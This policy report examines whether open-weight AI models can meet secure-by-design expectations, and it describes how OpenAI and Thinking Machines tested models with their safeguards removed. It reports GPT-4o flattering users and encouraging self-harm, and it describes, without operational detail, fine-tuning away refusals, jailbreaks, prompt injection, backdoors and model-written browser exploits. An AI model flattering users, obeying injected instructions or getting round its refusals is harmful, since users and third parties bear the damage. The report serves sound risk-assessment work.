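# Open-weight release of frontier AI models and secure-by-design requirements

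## What open weights are and what secure by design asks for

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download, run on their own machines and alter. Secure by design is the principle that the maker of a digital product, rather than its customers, carries the main burden of keeping it secure, from the first plans through years of maintenance. Many governments encourage AI developers to publish weights and also ask them to follow secure by design. The two are hard to reconcile because a developer is expected to keep its product secure throughout its life but cannot recall weights once it has published them.

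OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through OpenAI's own service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. That August, it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases and reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. If evaluators found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it could not force them to.

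### Weights, services and downloads

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights as multipliers, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve those predictions. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to a habit of declining certain requests, is stored in the weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, but anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

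People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that the model writes drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's refusals, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident.

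Most people who use AI never handle weights, because the provider keeps the model on its own servers and users reach it through a website or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Since every request passes through those servers, the provider can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model. These service-side safeguards don't apply to a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded. A refusal that the developer has trained into the model is a built-in safeguard and is included in the download. Developers can also bundle a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off.

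In practice the two routes overlap. Developers often also sell access to their open-weight models as a service, and other companies host such models for paying customers. A host can add its own filters and monitoring, but these cover only that host's customers.

"Open-weight" is also a narrower term than "open source". Open-source software comes with everything a competent outsider needs to study it, rebuild it and pass it on. For an AI model, that would include the training code and a full account of the training data, which developers rarely release. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, published the weights, data and training code of a national model. The missing parts matter to a scientist who wants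 to reproduce a result, but the weights are enough for someone who wants to run or alter the model. Licence terms are a weak restraint on use. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

### Secure by design

Software makers have long shipped products first and fixed them later, leaving customers to install the fixes at their own expense. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first published guidance aimed at changing this in April 2023. The fuller version, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, was issued in October 2023 jointly with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries. Its recommendations are not binding. The agencies call a product secure by design if it is "built in a way that reasonably protects against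 malicious cyber actors" getting into devices, data and connected systems, and they say the principles also apply to AI models.

The first of three principles is that makers take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, judging themselves by what happens to customers rather than by how much they spent on security. If a customer suffers a break-in because a protective setting was off, the maker should consider turning it on for everyone, free of charge. The second principle is "radical" transparency and accountability. Makers publish complete records of the vulnerabilities in their products, along with data such as the share of customers running the latest version. The agencies answer the concern that this gives attackers a roadmap by saying that attackers already succeed without one. The third principle is leadership from the top. Executives set business goals before any engineer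 starts designing, so the agencies want a named senior executive in charge of product security and regular reports to the board.

The practices that follow are fairly mundane:

- **Safe defaults.** The product arrives with its important protections on and without a shared default password. In place of a "hardening guide" that lists what customers must lock down, the maker writes a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of each protection they might turn off.
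- **Updates.** The maker supplies tools and free test licences that make upgrading less daunting, and looks for the root cause of a flaw so as to remove the whole class of similar ones.
- **Logging.** The product records security events by default, at no extra charge, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack.
- **Vulnerability disclosure.** The maker permits outsiders to test its products, promises them legal protection, and lets them publish what they find after a set time.

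A developer of open-weight models can do some of this as well as any other developer. It can test before publication, choose careful defaults, document the model and welcome reports of flaws. Updates and logging are harder, because a person who downloaded a model in order to misuse it has every reason to keep the version without the fix and to turn the logging off. CISA and its partners admit that a significant number of ordinary software customers also fail to keep their systems current. But those customers are usually neglecting their own interests, and a persistent reminder or an easier upgrade may persuade them to update.

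In November 2023 CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the approach to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from eighteen countries endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Among other things, the agencies advise providers to attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, to monitor and log user inputs, and to include automatic updates by default in every product. They wrote mainly for organisations that build on hosted models or access a model through an API, and the advice on monitoring reflects that. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, they advise it to tell users further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely. This advice fits open-weight developers best, but it only helps if downstream users want to use the model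 securely.

### Three things "security" can mean

The joint guidelines use "secure" to cover three different jobs. Providers should stop attackers from stealing a model, protect the model's users from attackers, and apply controls against malicious use, which protect outsiders from those users. People who argue about whether open weights are "secure" often have different jobs in mind, and publishing the weights affects each job differently.

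The developer of a closed model, meaning one available only through a service, has to protect the weights from theft because they are valuable and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic, for example, has to guard the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, its leading public model, for as long as they are worth stealing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and since then nobody has needed to break into its servers to get them. Publication ends the theft problem for that model, but one reason to fear theft is that the thief would have the model without any service-side safeguards, and now everyone who downloads it does. The integrity of the file still needs protection. NCSC and CISA advise developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone tampers with the weights.

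Open weights can both help and hurt efforts to protect a model's users from attackers. If a hospital downloads a model to summarise patient records, the records can stay in the building, where a breach at an AI provider cannot expose them. But the hospital then takes on security work that a provider would otherwise do. It has to check the file, because NCSC and CISA warn that imported weights could let an attacker run code on the machine that loads them, and should be treated as untrusted until they have been scanned and isolated. It also has to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. When researchers discover a new attack of this kind, a provider can update its service for all customers at once, while the hospital must learn of the problem and install the fix itself. A large hospital with a good IT department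 may well be safer overall with open weights, but a small clinic probably would not be, and secure by design exists largely to protect customers like the clinic.

**Protecting third parties from a model's users.** Firefox's code is public, so a repair to a security hole can be visible there before the update reaches people's computers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The potential victims are Firefox users who may never have heard of GLM-5.3. Z.ai could look for such requests on its own service and close the accounts behind them, but it can't see what copies of the model are used for elsewhere. Third parties therefore lose the protection of service-side safeguards and gain little in return.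 The main benefit to them is that defenders can download the same model and search for the holes themselves.

The 2023 secure-by-design guidance is mostly about protecting users. CISA and its partners define "safety" in a footnote as protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. A developer could therefore follow the guidance faithfully while serving a customer who wants to attack someone else. The lack of protection for third parties hardly matters for most software, because a spreadsheet program, for example, gives a criminal little help. When a model can write attacks, protecting third parties becomes the hardest part of reconciling secure by design with open weights.

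### Why publish weights, and how far open models trail

One argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can look inside a model, rerun tests and try out new safeguards without asking the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Another argument is local control, which has benefits beyond the hospital's privacy. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

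Competition is the argument for open weights that matters most to governments. Open models put pressure on prices and spread their makers' influence. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), judges that Chinese government support played a substantial role in the rise of the country's open models, and that their worldwide adoption may change which countries rely on whose technology. A government that hopes to lead through open release also risks helping its rivals, since many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. Firm numbers for the economic benefit are scarce. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced open-weight models and had to argue by analogy from open-source software and open science.

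How much this matters, for good or ill, depends on how capable the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index that puts models of different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day each day until a better open model appears; Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its launch in 2024, so on this measure the gap has not obviously been closing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and in May put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

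Open models appear to lag further behind closed ones in offensive cyber skills, which affect third parties most directly. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI researchers conclude that the gap has broadly held since.

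These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even if the gap stays constant, risk can rise because open models become more capable as the frontier advances. AISI treats the gap as the warning time before a capability becomes available without the protections that closed developers can apply. On the measures from late 2026, that warning time is roughly three to seven months.

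## The US AI Action Plan and CISA's guidance on open models

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its plan for winning what it calls a race for global dominance in AI. The plan has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text in an archive of AI policies. The White House encourages open-weight models under the first pillar and promotes secure-by-design AI under the second, but neither passage refers to the other. The two are compatible only because the White House uses "secure by design" in a narrow sense that has little to do with what people might do with a downloaded model.

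### Two passages in the Action Plan

The White House wants open models for several reasons. Startups can build on them without depending on a single provider, and businesses and agencies can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside provider. Researchers often need the weights to run rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards, so the White House wants America to have the leading ones. It says the decision to publish is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

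The plan then lists five actions, the first four of which concern research and computing power in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House science office and the National Science Foundation should help create a market where startups and academics can buy large-scale computing power without the long contracts that big cloud companies often require. The government should also give researchers more access to private companies' computing, models and data, build a lasting operation to run its shared AI research resource, and publish a new research strategy. Only the fifth action mentions open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, should bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. None of the five actions calls for developers to test a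 model before publishing it.

The secure-by-design passage of the AI Action Plan is about protecting AI systems from attackers who manipulate their inputs. Its examples include data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data, and privacy attacks, which can draw out information that a model learned in training. The White House wants the AI that the government relies on, particularly for national security, to withstand "spurious or malicious inputs". It calls on the Defense Department to keep refining its frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, working with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also calls on the intelligence office to publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, in consultation with the Defense Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body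 within the Commerce Department.

This is security for a model's users, by which the White House mainly means the government itself. A slightly broader passage on critical infrastructure calls for all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" to be secure by design and able to detect shifts in its own performance and signs of attack. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) notes that the White House did not define those applications and proposed no new spending. A power company that runs a downloaded model could meet the requirement by installing its own monitoring, so the requirement is not an argument against open weights.

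The Action Plan addresses misuse under its third pillar. It calls for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for CAISI to check foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. But the passage gives CAISI no instructions for what to do if it finds a serious risk in a model whose developer is about to publish the weights. The White House also says that because America leads, risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This reasoning fits badly with open release, because a preview is useful only until adversaries have the capability, and they can have it the same day an American company publishes the weights.

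The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praises the White House for treating cybersecurity and innovation as complementary, and expects the measures on open models to encourage secure development. The measures could plausibly improve security for users, since a federal agency can adopt an open model and harden it. The plan's text gives less support for expecting secure development, because the open-model measures attach no security conditions. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, complained to CyberScoop that the plan had no pillar for security and trust. President Trump returned to testing frontier models in a 2026 executive order, which a later section covers.

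### The earlier policy of monitoring

A year before the Action Plan, the government's position was to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. President Biden had ordered a study in October 2023, and NTIA received 332 public comments. The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), compares three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose the second because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future.

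NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. To count, a risk had to exceed those from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. This sensibly avoids blaming open models for everything that AI can do. But, as NTIA acknowledged, researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its developer has published it.

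NTIA proposed that officials watch closed models for early signs and track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open models matching it. AISI treats the same interval as warning time, and it is now roughly three to seven months. Officials would choose indicators and thresholds for each risk in advance. When an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider a response, such as restricting access to models. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks. Even with that capacity, the timing looks tight, since NTIA took five months to get from its request for comments to its report.

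Some of NTIA's factual judgments quickly became outdated. In 2024 it considered the added cyber risk from open weights unclear, and thought phishing and similar tricks might be the most significant part of that risk in the near term. Two years later, Lee reported that an open-weight model had written working attacks on Firefox, which is the kind of change the monitoring was meant to detect.

Compared with NTIA's three options, the Action Plan promotes openness, keeps some of the monitoring through CAISI's evaluations, and drops the thresholds. NTIA had warned that incentives for openness "may well exacerbate many of the risks". The White House's position became easier to defend after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, because American restraint achieves less if Chinese laboratories are going to publish strong models anyway.

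### CISA on harms that the deployer wants and doesn't want

CISA sent its views to NTIA during the consultation and published a short article based on them in July 2024. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* argues that the debate about open models resembles the 1990s debate about open-source software, and that AI developers can learn from how the software world dealt with it.

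CISA's first lesson is that companies that profit from shared code should help maintain it, and that the same goes for shared models. It cites an estimate that the world's open-source software cost $4.15 billion to produce and is worth $8.8 trillion. The next lesson comes from hacking tools that both defenders and criminals can use. Security experts argued for decades about whether to publish such tools, and CISA reports a general consensus that publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who in many cases would get the tools anyway. CISA also wants the operators of sites that distribute models to learn from package repositories, where programmers download shared code. It had worked with repository operators on a framework of voluntary security maturity levels (CISA, 2024).

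In the most useful part of the article, CISA distinguishes harms by whether the deployer, its word for whoever runs the model, wants them. A deployer might want to carry out a cyberattack or make a fake sexual image of a real person. A water company that uses a model, however, would like to avoid security holes in it. CISA thinks the unwanted harms deserve as much attention as the intended ones and are easier for developers to prevent, because the deployer wants to prevent them too. A developer can build the model to resist common weaknesses, and can train it on public data or in a publicly verifiable way so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

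CISA admits that deployers who intend harm will get around many protections, so it suggests other defences. Developers of widely distributed models might filter their training data so that the models never learn to make sexual images, and society can do more to support victims. Against cyberattacks, CISA mainly recommends making all software secure by design, so that attacks fail whether or not an AI wrote them.

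This moves the burden from the model's developer to the makers of everything the model might attack. It makes sense as a long-term aim, since a browser with fewer vulnerabilities is also safer against human attackers. But it doesn't fully deal with cases like Lee's, where Firefox's makers had already fixed the vulnerabilities and the danger was the delay before users received the fix. It also doesn't help with biological weapons, which the article doesn't discuss and for which there is no equivalent of better software.

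CISA concludes that open models have significant value and that the world should keep promoting their responsible release while reducing the harms. It also holds developers who publish weights without the training data responsible for ensuring that the model's outputs are safe and trustworthy, because users can do little to check such a model for vulnerabilities. CISA doesn't explain how a developer could ensure this after a deployer has altered the model.

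### What the advisory committee answered

CISA asked its outside advisers, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, to recommend ways to support secure-by-design outcomes in AI systems released on open-source terms and to protect the public and private sectors from misuse of models with widely available weights. The committee responded in October with *Open Source Security* (2024).

Nearly all of the committee's recommendations concern transparency. It wants developers to publish "transparency cards" that summarise a model and its training data, including where the data came from and whether the developer obtained it ethically. It also recommends that developers keep a copy of the data and publish a hash of it, so that anyone can later check whether a dataset is the one they declared. The committee says CISA should support a copyright exemption for researchers who need access to a model's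 data, and that the government could consider openness when choosing models. It made no recommendation aimed at misuse, though CISA had asked about it directly.

The committee knew software better than AI, and its report wrongly describes weights as something that companies apply to training data, when training produces the weights from the data. A matching hash proves only that a dataset hasn't changed since the developer published the hash, not that the developer trained the model on that dataset. To check that, an outsider might have to repeat the training, which the committee says can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in data and computing.

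### The 2026 guidance for federal agencies

CISA released a guide to open-source software for civilian federal agencies on July 30, 2026, according to Open Source For You (2026). CISA considers such software "no more or less risky than other software" (quoted in CyberScoop, *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*). The advantage is that agencies can examine the code instead of taking a vendor's word for its quality. *Open Source Code Just as Secure as Proprietary Software* lists four things CISA tells agencies to check before they trust a package: the code, the community that maintains it, how the project's leaders run it, and whether its default settings are secure.

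CISA tells agencies to approach "open source" AI systems (CISA's quotation marks) differently from other open-source software, because open-source licences for AI do not require enough transparency for anyone to judge whether a system is trustworthy. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* reports that, before deploying such a system, an agency should find out whether it can see enough of the training data and training process. If it can't, it should treat the system as proprietary software of incomplete provenance and manage the risks more strictly.

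The exception covers most of the models that the Action Plan is meant to encourage. Mozilla's survey suggests that hardly any notable release includes enough information about its training data, so an agency following CISA's rule would probably have to treat nearly all leading open-weight models as proprietary. These models are hard to inspect, and in one respect they are worse than proprietary software, because a vendor normally owes its customers timely updates and the publisher of free weights usually doesn't. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's work on open-source software, specifically praised the advice on running unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks.

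CISA's emphasis had also shifted since 2024. The article made the developer responsible for making an opaque model trustworthy, while the 2026 guide tells the deployer to be careful with one. That focus is expected in a guide for buyers, and large agencies can probably carry out the checks. The small businesses that NTIA is supposed to help adopt open models may find them much harder, and secure by design was supposed to spare such customers this work.

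### Which practices survive publication

CISA's distinction between harms that deployers want and harms they don't want is also useful for assessing secure-by-design practices once weights are public. Most of the practices still work when the deployer wants to be secure, though the deployer often has to do more itself, but few of them restrain a deployer who wants to do harm.

| Practice | Deployer who wants security | Deployer who wants to do harm |
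|---|---|---|
| Updates | Pass to the deployer | Lost |
| Safe defaults | Survive in the download | Lost once the deployer removes them |
| Logging | Passes to the deployer | Lost |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Survives, with more people able to test | Survives, but can help the attacker |
| Provenance records | Survive if the developer made them | Make little difference |

**Updates.** The deployer has to install each new version, which can take considerable work. A software update may change a few lines, whereas retraining can change all the weights. A hospital that fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the new one and test it again. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee describes a similar problem in software, where customers who have modified a program must redo their changes with every security fix, so they tend to fall behind. Software customers can often avoid this by getting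 the project to accept their changes into the shared version. A hospital has no routine way to do that with its fine-tuning, which may contain patient data and which other users wouldn't want.

**Safe defaults.** Trained-in refusals and a safe file format are part of the download, so an ordinary user gets both automatically. CISA's *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* asks that systems that load model files guard against attempts to run untrusted code. Anyone determined to remove the refusals can do so by fine-tuning, and NTIA notes that they can then pass the altered model on to others. Customers have always been able to turn off protections in ordinary software too, and CISA's "loosening guide" assumes that they may and warns them of the risk. But a customer who turns off a firewall is mostly risking their own data, while someone who strips a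 model's refusals in order to attack a hospital is risking other people's.

**Logging.** NTIA says that developers who publish weights give up the ability to control or see what their users do. A deployer can still keep logs, and some will prefer this because the records of their employees' questions stay in-house. The deployer would also have to do the performance monitoring that the Action Plan calls for in critical infrastructure. But the developer can't spot patterns across many customers. A closed provider can investigate if it sees twenty accounts asking for help with the same attack, whereas if twenty attackers each run a downloaded model on their own machines, no one sees more than one of them.

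**Vulnerability disclosure** is the practice that works best under open release, because outsiders can test the model freely and the developer can't cut off their access. CISA wants AI engineers to adopt the numbered identifiers that software makers use for known flaws, which would let a hospital, for example, check whether its model has one. By custom, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. But if the flaw is an easy way to strip out a model's refusals, a fix in the next version doesn't change the copies people already have, so publication teaches attackers a method that will keep working. Publication still helps honest deployers, who can add a filter or switch models.

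**Provenance records.** A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of a program's components. When the Log4Shell flaw appeared in a widely used piece of code, organisations with such lists could quickly find the affected programs, while others had to search system by system. In May 2026 CISA and its G7 partners published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of an AI version. *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (CSO Online, 2026) says it would cover models, datasets, software, providers and licences. The record can stay with the weights after release, and it would help identify every model trained on poisoned data. But someone who fine-tunes a model and republishes it has to extend the record, and may not do so.

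### How far open-source software is a guide

Most of this guidance compares open models with open-source software, a comparison that deserves some scepticism. Caleb Withers of the think tank CNAS, in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), credits open weights with some of the benefits of open-source software but also draws important distinctions between the two.

The comparison with open-source software holds best for reuse and maintenance. Published code is as hard to recall as published weights, and the software industry copes with old, vulnerable copies partly by paying for help. Open-source software comes "as is", without guarantees, but governments and large customers want somebody to be accountable. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee calls companies that take on this responsibility curators. Red Hat, for example, tests the free Linux operating system, supplies security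 fixes even for older versions, and charges for support. A company could do something similar for open-weight models by checking the files, testing each new version and warning customers of flaws. A clinic that can't manage a downloaded model itself might be quite safe with a curated one. For honest deployers, curation would make open weights compatible with secure by design.

The comparison with open source software first fails because language models are harder to inspect. The 2026 guide was partly a response to an attack on xz utils, a small compression tool found on many Linux systems. In 2024, an engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor that an attacker had hidden in the tool. Programmers could then read the malicious code and remove it. Someone who notices odd behaviour in a language model has no such code to read. Even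 a fully compliant "open source AI" may not come with its training data. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* explains that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires detailed information about the data but not the data itself.

CISA's lesson from hacking tools also applies less well to frontier models. Publishing a hacking tool does little harm if attackers could have written or stolen it anyway, but very few attackers could train a frontier model, so the argument works only if they can already get a comparable one. Often they can. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was well ahead of the best American one, so an attacker refused the American model could download the Chinese one. This excuses a developer who releases a model weaker than those already available, but not the developer who is first to release each new capability.

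The comparison with open-source software fails most clearly on who should be responsible for harm. The committee says liability depends on who caused the harm and who was best placed to prevent it. It would be unfair to hold open-source maintainers liable, since they are often unpaid volunteers with few resources, so "as is" is a reasonable bargain between them and the companies that use their work. But OpenAI, Meta and Amazon can afford to test a model before release, and nobody can take it back afterward. The victim of an attack using the model also never agreed to accept it "as is".

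## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing a model with its safeguards removed

Developers cannot take back an open-weight model, so they need to know before publishing it what people could do with it. They usually test safety by sending a model harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. For an open-weight model, this misses the main danger, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. A worst-case test removes the safeguards first and then measures what the model can do. OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and Thinking Machines ran a simpler one on its Inkling models in 2026. Both companies then published the weights.

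### Why refusals can't settle the question

One of OpenAI's biology tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scores zero because it refuses to answer. OpenAI then trained a version that would not refuse and that knew more biology, and it beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The zero is reassuring about ordinary users, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could get out of the model.

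*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training makes a model comply with harmful requests. Specialised training makes it more capable in a dangerous field. A model can also gain such capabilities by accident, for example when a company trains it for legitimate security work.

Removable refusals matter little if a model is still too weak to help much with severe harm after both kinds of training. If the model would be strong enough, its refusals are the only safeguard, and the developer should assume that somebody will remove them. The developer should then either add a protection that still works after the weights are published or not release them.

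*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, whereas a closed model can reasonably be judged with its provider's protections in place. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3.

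### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI considered an attacker with skilled engineers, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. It simulated the attack with its own system for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A version trained not to refuse rejected almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then made specialised versions for biology and cybersecurity. It published only an outline of the method and kept the altered models private.

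OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its best closed models, and with three open-weight models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model is rated "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below High, so an altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below it too. The version of o3 used in the comparison had no refusals in biology. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI got past their refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying.

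OpenAI gave the biology version extra training on biology material and on searching the web. Wallace and colleagues report four main tests:

| Test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
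| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Better than all three |

The altered model's one-point lead over o3 shouldn't carry much weight, because the two models in effect tied. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the released version, ranks o3 first on the same questions, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the difference at 1.2 percentage points. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests for OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

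For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. On that test, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also set up five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, and no model completed an attack on any of them without help.

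Wallace and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the small gain. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search, but the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and web search rarely helped with them. Its failures came mostly from weaknesses that would hurt it in any field: it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Repeated attempts could partly make up for this, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 attempts per puzzle would solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but not one who is privately searching a copy of a program for vulnerabilities.

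### The decision, and who could check it

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the extra training. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored nearly as well on most tests. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability.

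The comparison probably overstated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than other open models. OpenAI could not fine-tune its rivals' models in the same way or give them all the same tools, so it compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with models that could have been made more dangerous.

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, contributed 17 of the 22 and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent ones. Under OpenAI's terms, however, METR's recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and its review did not cover whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A non-disclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over the published review, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

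METR's remaining complaint was about the threshold for High. When METR asked what results would have met it, OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When pressed, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that OpenAI tested the model sensibly, but not that the model stayed below thresholds set in advance.

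The study now matters more for its method than for its conclusion, because open models have improved a great deal since. At its highest effort setting, gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of the software repairs in a test called SWE-bench Verified and correctly answered 14.9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In a table that Thinking Machines compiled in July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 80.6% of the repairs and GLM-5.2 correctly answered 40.1% of the exam. The companies ran the tests somewhat differently, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the newer models clearly did better. The change in cybersecurity is starker. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could get through an easy simulated network unaided, whereas in 2026 GLM-5.3 wrote the Firefox attacks that Lee reported. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open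 models might reach High.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026. It has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and accepts images and audio as well as text. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged Inkling was not the strongest model available and was selling it as a model that businesses could adapt to their own needs. Worst-case testing is especially relevant for such a model because criminals may also find it easy to adapt.

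Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own evaluations, which had three parts. The first tested whether the models had knowledge of weapons and offensive cybersecurity, and whether they could use it in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including harmful requests to a model operating tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, which also shows whether a model refuses too much. In all three, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

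Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling, each for a different purpose:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
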